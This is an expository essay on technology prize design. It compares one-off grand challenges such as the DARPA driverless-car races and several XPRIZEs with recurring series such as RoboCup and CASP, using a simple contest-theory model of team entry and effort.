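# One-off grand challenges and recurring competitions as sources of technical progress

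## What one-off challenges and recurring series are

A technology competition is a contest in which an organiser sets a technical task, opens it to outside teams and rewards those who do best. Governments, foundations and companies run such competitions to draw effort towards problems that markets and research grants have left unsolved. In 1714, for example, the British government offered a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea, and the reward eventually went to John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker. Some competitions have a single hard goal and end once a team meets it, while others return every year or two with a new edition of much the same task. A funder with a fixed budget can choose either form, and the choice affects who enters, how much they invest and what everyone else learns from the result.

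### Prizes announced in advance

An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for reaching a stated goal or doing best at a stated task. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, calls these prizes "targeted" and uses "blue-sky" for prizes like the Nobel, which honour work that nobody specified beforehand. A targeted prize can steer researchers to a particular problem, while a blue-sky prize can at most make a whole field more attractive.

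Economists call inducement prizes a "pull" mechanism because the funder pays for a result. Grants are a "push" mechanism because they fund research whether or not it succeeds. To award a grant well, a funder has to judge which applicant is most capable and what the work should cost. A prize sponsor only has to describe the result it wants, and teams that believe they can deliver it come forward. Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes, considers this the main advantage of prizes when the route to a solution is unclear. The drawback is that contestants carry the risk, and several of them may pay for the same work.

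Cash is rarely the whole reward. In most modern prizes the contestants keep their patents, and winning also brings publicity and credibility with investors. Some contests have offered only fame. In 1696, for example, the mathematician Johann Bernoulli publicly challenged his peers to find the curve down which a bead slides fastest from one point to another. Five solutions arrived, one of them unsigned and probably Newton's.

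### Fixed target or fixed date

A contest with a fixed target gives the prize to the first team to reach a stated threshold, however long that takes, while one with a fixed date gives it to the entry judged best at the deadline, whatever its quality. Practitioners call these "first-past-the-post" and "best-in-class" competitions. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) credits the distinction to *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995), an economic analysis of contests with a preset prize.

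A fixed target rewards speed, but the funder must write down a goal that anyone can check and may wait decades for a winner. The Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for solving any of several classic mathematical problems, work this way. A fixed date lets the funder set a vaguer goal and reward quality or novelty, but makes judging harder. According to *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field*, by Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues, a fixed-date tournament should in theory do at least as well as a race to a target, but the race may prevent the waste caused by too many people taking part.

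### One final or many editions

A one-off challenge has one goal and one final, and its organisers do not plan to repeat it once a team has won. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks in a craft able to carry three people. The DARPA Grand Challenge, created by the US Department of Defense's research agency, was a long-distance race for driverless vehicles.

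A recurring series is a competition that organisers hold at regular intervals under rules that carry over, with changes, from one edition to the next. RoboCup is an annual international robotics tournament best known for robot football. Kaggle is an online platform where companies and researchers post data-science problems, each with its own data, deadline and public ranking of entries.

Many contests combine features of both. DARPA ran its desert race in 2004 and again in 2005, then moved to city driving in 2007. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) lists the DARPA contests as "annual or biannual races", and NASA's Centennial Challenges, a set of space-technology prizes, as a mixture of annual and one-time events. A typical problem on Kaggle appears only once, but the same people can enter one contest after another with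 the same skills and much of the same code. For a funder, the label matters less than how much a team can reuse the next time, which can be quantified.

### A small model of entry and effort

Contest theory, a branch of economics, treats a competition as a game in which rivals spend resources to improve their odds of winning. In the simplest version, a team's chance of winning equals its share of everything the teams spend. If team *i* spends x and all the teams together spend X, its expected gain is

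V · x/X − x

where V is the value of the prize. Another dollar raises the team's odds by (X − x)/X², so the team keeps spending until V(X − x)/X² has fallen to 1. With n equal teams, X is n times x, and the condition gives

spending per team = V(n − 1)/n²

Each team wins V with probability 1/n and keeps V/n² on average after its spending. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, derives both results as a special case of a more general formula.

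The formula applies to both ways of ending a contest. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) recounts the standard version of a race to a fixed target, in which each team succeeds at a random moment and more effort shortens its expected wait. In that version, a team's chance of being first is again its share of the total effort.

Teams may also face an entry cost F that they must pay before they can compete, such as the price of building a vehicle. In *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002), teams decide one after another whether to pay it. They keep entering as long as V/n² covers F, so the field stops growing at about √(V/F) teams.

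If a single prize is worth $10 million and entry costs $100,000, the ratio of prize to entry cost is 100, its square root is 10, and ten teams enter. If the same money is split into ten yearly prizes of $1 million and teams must pay the entry cost every year, the ratio drops to 10 and only three teams enter. A fourth team would expect to keep $62,500 before paying the $100,000 entry cost, so it would not enter. But if a team can pay once and use the same equipment for ten years, the cost is $10,000 a year, the ratio returns to 100, and ten teams enter.

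The table also shows the spending, and includes a case in which half of the entry cost recurs each year. The calculations ignore interest and assume that teams stay for the whole decade.

| Design | Teams | Spent on the task over the whole programme | Spent on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $10m | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m |
| Ten prizes of $1m, entry cost due every year | 3 | $6.7m | $3.0m |
| Ten prizes of $1m, half the entry cost due again each year | 4 | $7.5m | $2.2m |
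| Ten prizes of $1m, entry cost due once | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m |

In this model, splitting the prize money matters only because of entry costs. For a given number of teams, spending is proportional to the prize, so ten prizes of a tenth the size produce exactly as much work as one. Splitting changes how many teams enter and how much of their money goes to entry costs. The table shows that even when half of the equipment survives from year to year, four teams enter a series instead of ten.

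The result depends on how much effort, rather than luck, decides the winner. Corchón's general formula has a parameter for this, which the worked example sets to 1. Halving it gives luck more weight, so teams spend less on the task and more of the prize is left to attract newcomers. The single $10 million prize then draws 50 teams, while each yearly prize, with a new entry cost every year, draws five. The gap in the number of teams widens from about threefold to tenfold. Total spending on the task differs less, at $4.9 million against $4.0 million.

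More competitors do not always produce better results. In Taylor's analysis, each researcher puts in less effort as rivals join, and a sponsor does better to limit entry than to leave it open. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, point out that more participants make it more likely that somebody solves the problem, but that with hundreds of entries it is harder to tell a good method from a lucky one.

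V also has to include everything a winner gains, so a funder who knows only the purse cannot calculate the number of entrants from the formula. In the model, teams never spend more in total than the prize is worth to them, but in the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge they invested about ten times the purse, according to Challenge Works. Reputation and later contracts presumably made up much of the difference.

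### What the model leaves out

**Learning between rounds.** Teams in a real series can study last year's winner, whereas the worked example treats every year as identical. Deck and Kimbrough explain that copying can bring success sooner, but that a team that expects to copy has a reason to delay its own costly work. Published failures can also discourage teams. Suppose two teams think a goal is 80% likely to be achievable, and each attempt at an achievable goal works half the time. If both try and fail, a rational observer should lower that estimate to 50%.

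Deck and Kimbrough tested this kind of discouragement in a laboratory with 56 participants, who chose between a sure $6 and a chance to draw a poker chip worth $40, without knowing whether the bag held any winning chips. They attempted the draw most often when the organisers kept first-round results private and split the prize among everyone who succeeded. Because nobody can learn a better way of drawing chips, the experiment isolates discouragement but cannot show whether publishing results helps in engineering, where rivals' methods are worth copying.

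In the model, someone always wins the prize, but real funders sometimes keep their money, and may be right to. In 1992 a group of US electric utilities offered $30 million for a more efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical specifications the next year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 refrigerators by 1997. Sales fell short and, as Williams recounts, the company never received the prize.

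This risk depends directly on the number of teams. For the simplest race with a deadline, *Tournaments with a Standard* puts the best deadline at the average time one team working alone would need. If the teams' luck is independent, the chance that all of them miss this deadline is about 37% with one team, 5% with three and well under 0.01% with ten. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because if there is a 20% chance that the goal is impossible, no number of teams can push the risk of failure below 20%. The organiser of a recurring series has another chance to adjust the goal, whereas the organiser of a one-off challenge has to get it roughly right at the start.

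**Information for outsiders.** Investors, regulators and other researchers learn from a contest without entering it, and V includes none of that value. Williams describes the Ansari XPRIZE as a demonstration that private spaceflight was feasible, with no product ready for customers. A series can also show outsiders regularly how good the best methods are. CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has done so every two years since 1994, using structures known only to the organisers. Stolovitzky and colleagues argue that researchers who choose their own data and measure of success tend to overrate their own methods, and that such tests correct this bias.

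### Three views and the questions between them

These omissions allow three views of how to spend prize money. Supporters of the single large challenge hold that one big purse and one memorable goal attract teams and investment that a series of small prizes would not. Supporters of the recurring series reply that progress comes from teams that stay together and build on each other's work between editions. Others would combine the two, for instance using regular contests to build up a field and a large prize to overcome a particular obstacle.

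The disagreement is partly about whether prizes create work that would not otherwise have been done, which economists call additionality. In the model, every dollar counts as new effort, but a laboratory may enter a contest with a project it would have finished anyway. Williams explains that measuring additionality requires estimating how the technology would have developed without the prize. Few studies do this successfully. In 2026, Challenge Works still described the evidence as emerging, though it found that the convincing studies pointed to positive effects on intermediate outcomes.

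*Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) counts thousands of machine-learning competitions a year and notes that many are soon forgotten. A contest does lasting good only if its methods, code, people or products spread beyond the contestants. One large event may launch companies before its teams disperse, while a yearly contest may sustain a community whose members share their work mainly with each other.

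Rising scores in a recurring series, which supporters often cite as evidence of progress, can come from better technology, but also from an easier task, a change in the scoring rules or entries tuned to the test. A one-off challenge with a fixed target avoids comparing years, but it yields only one observation, and a goal that a team meets once under contest conditions may still be far from everyday use.

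## The case for a single large challenge

Advocates of the single large challenge argue that some problems have too few people trying to solve them. Research money may exist, but it goes to the same few groups, and most capable people have never considered the problem or think it hopeless. The advocates propose setting one hard goal, offering a large prize for reaching it and letting anyone try. DARPA made this case after its driverless vehicle races. The XPRIZE Foundation, a US non-profit that has run public prizes for 30 years, has built its whole programme on the idea, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps donors fund science and technology, recommends it to new sponsors.

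### The argument

A goal that is easy to picture reaches people who never read calls for grant proposals. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Prize Competitions* contrasts a new vaccine, which drug companies are the obvious candidates to develop, with problems that belong to no single industry. Driverless vehicles were a problem of the second kind in the early 2000s, when it was unclear whether a carmaker, a university or a garage team would build one first. According to the guide, a prize needs a clear goal that can be reached in the time allowed, and contestants who accept that they may lose. When only a few teams could do the work, the guide favors a grant or a contract.

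Advocates also stress that the sponsor pays only for success. A prize researcher writing in The Conversation says contestants accept these terms for many reasons besides the cash, including the hope of a new job, the chance to learn and the wish to take part in something important. Because the prize money comes only at the end, teams must also find their own backers, which brings in outside investment.

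A contest date forces teams to make separate parts work together. If a robot depends on ten components that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole machine works about 60% of the time. A researcher can publish a paper on any one component without facing this problem, but a contestant has to solve it by a set date at a site someone else chose. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a $10 million contest for remote-controlled robots that ran from 2018 to 2022. The organisers let only the judges operate the machines, after less than an hour of training, so no team could rely on an expert operator.

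For a contest in which robots searched a room for listed objects, Helmer, Meger and colleagues built a vision system that kept working while the robot moved. In *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2009), they doubt that any of them would have built it otherwise, since work on a robot that stops to look is just as easy to publish. The contest ran in successive years, however, so the argument from deadlines supports a recurring series as well as a single large prize.

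A single large challenge can also change beliefs about what is achievable. One success shows that a goal can be reached, whereas failed attempts only lower observers' confidence that it can. A public demonstration is therefore most useful where doubt is widespread, and it can reach investors, generals and legislators who would not read a technical paper. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* credits its races with creating a "mindset and research community" that made fleets of autonomous vehicles a near certainty. This is the agency's assessment of its own programme, and in a longer retrospective DARPA (2014) concedes that the effects are hard to quantify.

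### The DARPA races

Around 2000, the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*). DARPA wanted machines that could replace people on dangerous jobs such as supply convoys, and ideas from beyond its usual contractors. It offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself 142 miles in under ten hours through the desert from near Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada.

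Fifteen vehicles started DARPA's race on 13 March 2004, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, covering about 7.5 miles, roughly 5% of the course. Buntz reports that it got stuck on a rock, while Helmer and colleagues say it flipped over and caught fire. DARPA did not award the $1 million prize and announced the next day that it would hold a second race.

For that race DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million. It received 195 entries, up from 106 the first time, and chose 23 vehicles to start on 8 October 2005. All but one went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004, and five completed the 132-mile course in southern Nevada. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes, an average of about 19 miles an hour. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came next, Sandstorm in 7 hours 5 minutes and H1ghlander in 7 hours 14 minutes. Kat-5, entered by a Louisiana insurance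 company, took 7 hours 30 minutes. TerraMax, a military truck from the manufacturer Oshkosh, finished the next day after almost 13 hours of driving, well over the time limit.

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 instead required vehicles to drive through a staged city in Victorville, California, obeying the state's traffic rules among other moving cars, some robotic and some driven by people. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. Tartan Racing, a team led by Carnegie Mellon, won the $2 million first prize on a combination of time and correct driving.

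| Race | Course | First prize | Starters | Finishers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1m | 15 | 0 | None; best run about 7.5 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2m | 23 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours | Stanford, 6 h 53 min |
| November 2007 | Staged city streets with traffic | $2m | 11 | 6 | Tartan Racing |

The races support some parts of the argument better than others. They did change expectations. Helmer and colleagues recall that, before the first race, many people believed the task was beyond existing technology. Four organisations finished in 2005, so nobody could attribute the result to one team's luck.

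The evidence on outsiders is mixed. A high school entered in 2004, and an insurance company with no history in robotics came fourth in 2005. But two universities with strong robotics groups took the first three places that year and the first two in 2007. Helmer and colleagues list good funding and the participation of leading research institutions among the reasons for the contest's success. The prize seems to have drawn experts to the problem at least as much as it brought in amateurs.

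DARPA paid only for success in its desert races, but for the Urban Challenge it also gave 11 teams development contracts of up to $1 million each in advance. Hauser and colleagues think such support makes top laboratories and companies much more interested in taking part. If so, the prize money alone was not enough for the harder task.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

DARPA gave the teams the exact route only two hours before the start, as a list of GPS waypoints that marked a corridor. The corridor contained rocks, ditches and drops, so a vehicle could not just steer from point to point. Each team had to decide how much to plan in advance from maps and how much to leave to the vehicle's sensors.

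In 2004 Carnegie Mellon relied heavily on maps. Its staff had collected terrain data and aerial images of the region, and they used the two hours to draw a detailed path for Sandstorm. The usefulness of such a path depends on the accuracy of the map and of the vehicle's estimate of its own position. For 2005 the team kept its planners, improved the sensors, added a second vehicle and tested both vehicles over long distances.

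Stanford put more of its work into software that interpreted the ground as the car drove. Its car, Stanley, was a modified Volkswagen Touareg with five laser scanners on its roof, each aimed at a different distance ahead. These scanners, known as lidars, measure distance by timing the reflection of a laser beam. As the car moved forward, the beams swept over the ground, and the software combined their readings into a map of heights. It marked an obstacle wherever neighbouring points differed in height by more than about 15 centimetres.

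This rule fails on rough ground because the car pitches and the software can only estimate its tilt. An error of one degree shifts the apparent height of a point 30 metres away by about half a metre, enough for the software to detect an obstacle where there is none. The Stanford team therefore had the software estimate the probability that each height difference was real. If the scanners had measured two points at different moments, the software gave the comparison less weight, since the error in the estimated tilt could have changed in between.

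The team used machine learning to set those weights. A person drove the car over desert tracks, and the program treated the ground under the wheels as examples of safe terrain and the strips on either side as likely obstacles. It then adjusted the weights until its labels matched the driver's choices, so the engineers didn't have to label terrain by hand.

According to Buntz, the lasers had a range of only about 30 to 40 metres, which limited the car's safe speed. A colour camera covered the ground beyond that. The software learned the colours of ground it had just classified as drivable from the laser data, then looked for similar ground farther away. It repeated this step continually so that it could adapt when the surface changed from gravel to dry lake bed. Stanley used the camera only to decide how fast to go, and steered by the lasers.

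The last miles ran through Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road beside a sheer drop. There the line through DARPA's points differed from the safe line, and the software repeatedly shifted the car sideways within the corridor. In their paper on the car, which Buntz quotes, the Stanford engineers estimated that driving 66 centimetres farther left would have been fatal in many places.

Learned terrain classification cannot fully explain the leap, however. Carnegie Mellon's vehicles depended more on advance planning, and they finished only 11 and 20 minutes behind Stanley, one of them after engine trouble while in the lead. Teams using either approach had 18 more months to develop and test their vehicles, and they knew from the first race how vehicles fail in the desert. The 2004 and 2005 courses also differed, so the distances are not strictly comparable, but no plausible difference in difficulty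 would explain a jump from 7.5 miles to 132.

Before the Urban Challenge, David Hall, an audio engineer whose company Velodyne had entered the desert races, developed a spinning lidar with 64 beams that scanned in every direction. It cost $75,000, and five of the six finishers in 2007 used it.

### The Ansari XPRIZE

The XPRIZE Foundation's first contest, announced in 1996, offered the $10 million prize for private spaceflight described in the previous section. Peter Diamandis, who created the foundation, wanted to show that the right financial incentive could get private teams to do what only governments had done. The foundation did not have the $10 million, so it bought an insurance policy that would pay out if a team won by the end of 2004.

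Mojave Aerospace Ventures won less than three months before the deadline. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan built its SpaceShipOne with money from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and the craft made the two required flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004. Allen spent about $25 million, two and a half times the prize. By the foundation's count, the 26 teams together spent more than $100 million.

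The earlier model implies that winning was worth at least $100 million, ten times the cash prize and the same ratio as in the Lunar Lander Challenge. But Allen may have wanted a spacecraft regardless of the prize, and other teams may have overestimated their chances. If so, the ratio is weaker evidence for the power of prize money than advocates suppose.

The win clearly showed that SpaceShipOne could make the required flights with its pilot and enough ballast to stand in for two passengers, as the rules allowed, but it showed little beyond that. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology for space tourism and flew its first commercial mission in 2023, almost 19 years after the prize.

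### Carbon removal and wildfire

The largest recent test of the model is XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which the Musk Foundation funded with $100 million in 2021. More than 1,300 teams took part. To qualify for the main awards, a finalist had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air or oceans within a year and show how its method could grow to a billion tonnes a year. In April 2025 the judges gave the $50 million grand prize to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India. The rock reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater and keeps it out of the atmosphere. NetZero, which turns crop waste into charcoal for soil, received $15 million. Vaulted Deep, which pumps organic waste underground, received $8 million, and UNDO, another rock-spreading company, received $5 million.

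This result illustrates the advantage of setting a goal and leaving the method open. None of the four largest awards went to a machine that extracts carbon dioxide directly from the air, although such machines received much of the public attention in 2021 and a grant-maker might well have backed them.

It also shows where the argument from public demonstration is weaker. Anyone can see a car cross a finish line, but basalt weathers over years across open fields, so judges have to estimate the weathering from samples and models, and a sceptic can dispute the estimate. The rules also made the contest less of an all-or-nothing bet, because the foundation paid out $20 million before the final, in student awards and $1 million each to 15 promising teams.

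XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition that began in 2023, ended in September 2026 without a winner of its main prize for autonomous firefighting. The task was as easy to picture as the desert race. Organisers lit a fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres of Alaskan wilderness, and a team's drones and sensors had ten minutes to find it and put it out without human intervention, while ignoring decoys such as barbecues and campfires. Each team had an eight-hour trial with up to three fires. The main prize was $3.5 million, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*.

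The journalist Omar Mouallem, who attended the finals in June, reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that 29 teams qualified, 15 reached the semifinals and five won places in the finals in Alaska. FireSwarm Solutions of Canada withdrew because it had raised investment and wanted to concentrate on customers. Data Blanket also dropped out. Wildfire Quest, which paired Californian high-school students with drone companies, had to improvise after aviation regulators did not approve its device for carrying water, and it withdrew hours before its test.

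Three teams remained. Anduril, an American defence company, combined a sensor tower, surveillance aircraft and drones that drop balls of fire retardant. Dryad Networks, a German firm, set out 170 solar-powered sensors that detect gases from smouldering fires, and sent drones to check the alarms. AURA Foresight had joined only weeks earlier, when a place opened up. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes the team's "Home Depot approach" of linking cameras and commercial drones through its own software.

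Anduril, the best-resourced finalist, failed to detect its first two fires. The judges let it choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its firefighting drones and trying once more, and it tried again. According to EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026), all three teams passed the detection stage and two of them attacked a fire, but none put one out in time. A team could apparently pass the detection stage without being fast enough to finish in time. Dryad Networks' *Dryad榮獲國際XPRIZE野火獎（XPRIZE Wildfire Award）自動野火偵測與滅火獎* (2026) gives 12 minutes for detecting and confirming the fire, longer than the ten allowed for the whole task.

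XPRIZE still awarded $4.55 million across the competition (XPRIZE, 2026). Anduril received $1.2 million and a separate $1 million bonus for accurate detection, Dryad received $800,000, and AURA received $500,000. *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* (Attwood, 2026) credits AURA's award to robotics researchers at the University of Bristol. Five teams received another $1.05 million in a parallel contest to detect fires from space, according to MyRadar (2026), one of the five.

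Wildfire supports the argument about deadlines more strongly than a win might have. All the necessary pieces existed, with sensors that could detect smoke, cameras that could tell a campfire from a dangerous blaze, and drones that could drop water. The final showed that getting them to work together within ten minutes was the hard part, which separate laboratory tests would probably not have revealed.

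Mouallem suggests that the lack of a winner might mean XPRIZE had chosen a problem worthy of a prize. That may be right, but it is a dangerous defence, because if a win shows that the prize worked and a failure shows that the problem was hard enough, no result can count against the method. Advocates need to say in advance what a useful failure looks like. For Wildfire, a reasonable test is whether any of the finalists' systems puts out fires unaided within the next few years.

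### Prizes that ended without a contest

The Google Lunar XPRIZE tested the model on a much more expensive goal. In 2007 Google put up $30 million, including $20 million for the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-quality video. Organisers extended the deadline several times. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the end of March, and the grand prize expired. The researcher in The Conversation blames this partly on open entry, which probably let in teams without the experience for a lunar mission, and partly on the 2008 financial crisis, which made it harder to raise funds.

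XPRIZE replied that the contest had achieved much of its purpose anyway. It had paid more than $5 million for progress along the way, such as tests of landing systems, and by its count the teams had raised more than $300 million. One team, Israel's SpaceIL, launched a lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019, and the foundation gave the team $1 million. These are achievements, but not the one the prize was offered for, and money raised measures effort rather than results. The episode also weakens the claim that a deadline focuses effort, since teams that have seen a deadline extended several times have reason to expect another extension.

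The Archon Genomics XPRIZE failed for the opposite reason. When the foundation announced it in 2006, reading a person's complete DNA cost millions of dollars. The $10 million prize was for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at no more than $10,000 each. The foundation later changed the target to 30 days and $1,000 a genome, with a strict standard of accuracy. In August 2013, weeks before the contest was to start, it cancelled the prize. Only two teams had registered. Diamandis explained that companies could already sequence a genome for under $5,000 in a few days, and commercial competition was driving the price down without a contest.

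An advocate can fairly say that cancelling the sequencing prize saved the sponsor's money, which a grant programme could not have recovered. The better lesson is that sequencing was a poor choice of problem. It had a large market and well-funded companies, so it did not meet Renaissance Philanthropy's own rule that a prize should attract people who would not otherwise work on a problem. FireSwarm withdrew from the wildfire final for a similar reason, on a smaller scale. Once a team has investors and customers, a prize has to compete with them for the team's time.

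Together, the Lunar and Archon prizes show how narrow the range of suitable goals is. A sponsor has to guess, years ahead, what is too hard for the market and still possible for contestants. Some organisers revise the goal after setting it. The organisers of the Avatar contest first required an untrained operator at least 100 kilometres from the robot. They later allowed brief training, and they dropped the distance after realising that it added little delay compared with other parts of the system. The contest awarded its prizes, and its example suggests that a single large challenge works better when its rules can change early on.

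### Was the Grand Challenge a one-off?

The most awkward objection to a single large challenge is that its advocates' favourite example, the DARPA Grand Challenge, succeeded only on its second running. If DARPA had stopped on 14 March 2004, after a first race in which no one won the $1 million prize and the best vehicle travelled 7.5 miles, the challenge would now be listed with the Google Lunar XPRIZE as a failed prize.

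Advocates answer that the two races were one challenge. Renaissance Philanthropy describes DARPA as continuing the competition in 2005, and its summary combines the second race's $2 million purse with the first race's 142-mile course. The reply has some force, because the 2005 race was a second attempt at a goal that nobody had met, and DARPA never repeated the desert race after Stanley won.

Still, the second attempt succeeded partly for reasons that supporters of a recurring series emphasise. Sandstorm and TerraMax had both started in 2004, and H1ghlander came from Sandstorm's team, so three of the five finishers built directly on the first race. The number of entries also rose by 84%, whereas doubling the prize raises it by only about 40% in the previous section's model. Publicity from the first race and the vehicles that returning teams already owned probably explain part of the difference.

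Newcomers also benefited. Stanford and the insurance company's team had not raced in 2004, yet they finished first and fourth. They could see which failures had stopped the early vehicles, and the goal had not changed. The advocates' best reply is that repetition gave the field a second chance, while the fixed goal, the larger purse and the prospect of being first to finish gave strong newcomers a reason to join. An annual race with a modest prize might have kept the 2004 teams going without attracting Stanford, though nobody can test this.

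Whether a sponsor can offer a second attempt depends on how much a failure costs. A vehicle that gets stuck in the desert can race again after repairs, so much of its entry cost carries over. A lander that crashes on the Moon can't be reused, and the next attempt needs another launch. A single large challenge is therefore safer when contestants can fail cheaply and try again, and much riskier for a Moon landing.

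Sponsors have drawn different conclusions from this. XPRIZE has closed the Wildfire competition and moved on to a 12-to-15-month phase of helping teams put their systems to use, so the finalists have no second final to prepare for. DARPA planned its later Robotics Challenge as three events from the start, to give teams time to apply what they learned in one to the next. After the teams did well in the second event, DARPA made the last one harder.

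## The case for a recurring series

The driverless vehicles crossed the desert on their second attempt, and supporters of recurring series argue that sponsors should plan for many attempts from the start. They believe most technical progress comes from small improvements that teams publish and copy from one another, so a funder should pay for a dependable test and keep it running for years. The founders of RoboCup made this case for robotics in the 1990s, and a group of American researchers proposed it as national policy for AI in 2019. Outside robotics, supporters point to the protein contest CASP and to the ImageNet challenge, which tested how well programs recognised the contents of photographs each year from 2010 to 2017.

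### A goal decades away

In *RoboCup*, Kitano, Asada and colleagues gave public appeal as one of two reasons for building a research programme around football. They reserved the term "grand challenge" for goals that would change society, and admitted that a football-playing robot would not. They called RoboCup a "landmark project", a goal that excites people and forces researchers to develop useful technology on the way. Their model was the Apollo programme, which reached the Moon after two preparatory programmes had put astronauts into orbit. RoboCup's original target was a robot team that could beat Brazil's World Cup side. The founders expected this to take decades, if not centuries, so they set a first milestone of playing reasonably well under modified rules.

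They also wanted a standard problem on which researchers could compare methods. Researchers had used chess this way for years, partly because a chess program has a numerical rating that anyone can follow. By 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, the founders thought the field needed a harder problem. In chess, the position stays still while the computer thinks and both players see the whole board, whereas a robot footballer sees only part of a moving scene and has to cooperate with teammates who make their own decisions.

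A single prize for beating the World Cup champions would have gone unclaimed for decades, and researchers would have learned little from it in the meantime. The founders instead planned a regular series, modeled on Formula One. They also created a league in which software players compete over a network on a simulated pitch, so a team could enter without building a robot. This cut the entry cost to little more than the price of a computer.

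### The common task

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces a similar method to American research on speech and language. By the late 1970s, US funders had largely lost faith in speech recognition and machine translation, partly because nobody could check one laboratory's claims against another's. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, revived the funding on the condition that every team work on the same data and let a government standards laboratory score its results.

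In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework and credits it with much of the success of machine learning. It has three parts: a public set of training data, competitors working on the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they have never seen.

In Liberman's experience, error rates under this system fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. If the error starts at 30% and falls by a fifth every year, it reaches about 3% after ten years, although no single year's improvement is dramatic. On this account, a sponsor who stops after one edition gives up most of the gain.

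The method spread beyond speech. *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023) credits TREC, a US government series on text search that began in the early 1990s, with consolidating its field and speeding up the development of search engines.

### The 2019 proposal

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) recommends "sustained community-driven AI challenges". It is based on workshops held by the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The roadmap acknowledges that contests with million-dollar rewards, such as the XPRIZEs and DARPA's Robotics Challenge, attract attention and prompt creative solutions, but argues that these solutions are too specific to one contest to be of general use and rarely contain the new ideas that transform research.

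They list nine features that a better system should have, and four of them explain how it would work:

- **Participation from below.** The contestants design the challenges and the rules together.
- **Regular updates.** Organisers change the rules as research advances, so that each edition directs teams to the next unsolved problem.
- **Built-in metrics.** The community develops its own measures of progress, drawing on what it learns from analysing the entries.
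- **A cycle of competing and sharing.** After each contest the teams meet to explain their methods, release their software and revise the rules before they compete again.

Gil and Selman take RoboCup as their model. Contestants in each of its leagues elect the committee that writes the rules, and the committee favours problems that researchers expect to study anyway in their funded projects. Teams therefore need few extra resources to take part, but it is harder to tell how much research the contest adds.

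The proposal would keep grants. Gil and Selman also want national research centres that would oversee the challenges. Each centre would cost about $100 million a year for at least ten years. Teams in their series would usually have salaries and a laboratory already, unlike XPRIZE teams, which have to find their own backers.

Gil and Selman offer no data for the claim that big prizes produce narrow solutions, and Velodyne's spinning lidar, which grew out of the DARPA races and spread to rival teams, is a counterexample. They also criticise competitions built on common datasets and scoreboards for isolating small, unconnected problems, which describes ImageNet fairly well. Supporters of recurring series therefore agree on repetition but disagree about the task. Donoho's framework works best when the task is narrow enough for a computer to score, while Gil and Selman want the task to grow until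 it combines many abilities.

### One edition of CASP

CASP shows how a complete cycle works. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take a laboratory months to determine by experiment. CASP's organisers ask laboratories for structures they have worked out but not yet published. For the 2024 edition, 56 groups in 15 countries supplied 101 of these targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 2026). Starting in May, the organisers released the amino-acid sequences, and 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions.

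The organisers then compare each prediction with the experimental structure. For single proteins, their main score runs from 0 to 100. They lay the predicted chain over the real one, find the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and average the four percentages. If 60% of the chain is within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of it within 8, the prediction scores 82.5.

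Independent assessors interpret the results. In Kryshtafovych's timetable for 2024, the assessment stays blind until the assessors meet, shortly before the December conference where everyone sees the results. Assessors cannot favour a famous laboratory, and contestants cannot tune their programs to the answers. Other series prevent such tuning in other ways. Helmer and colleagues describe a European image-recognition contest that used new test data every year so that nobody could tailor a program to one collection. Robohub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award* reports that RoboCup@Home, the household-robot league, buys groceries near the venue and gives robots two days to learn up to 50 objects. However, the league's scores from different years are hard to compare.

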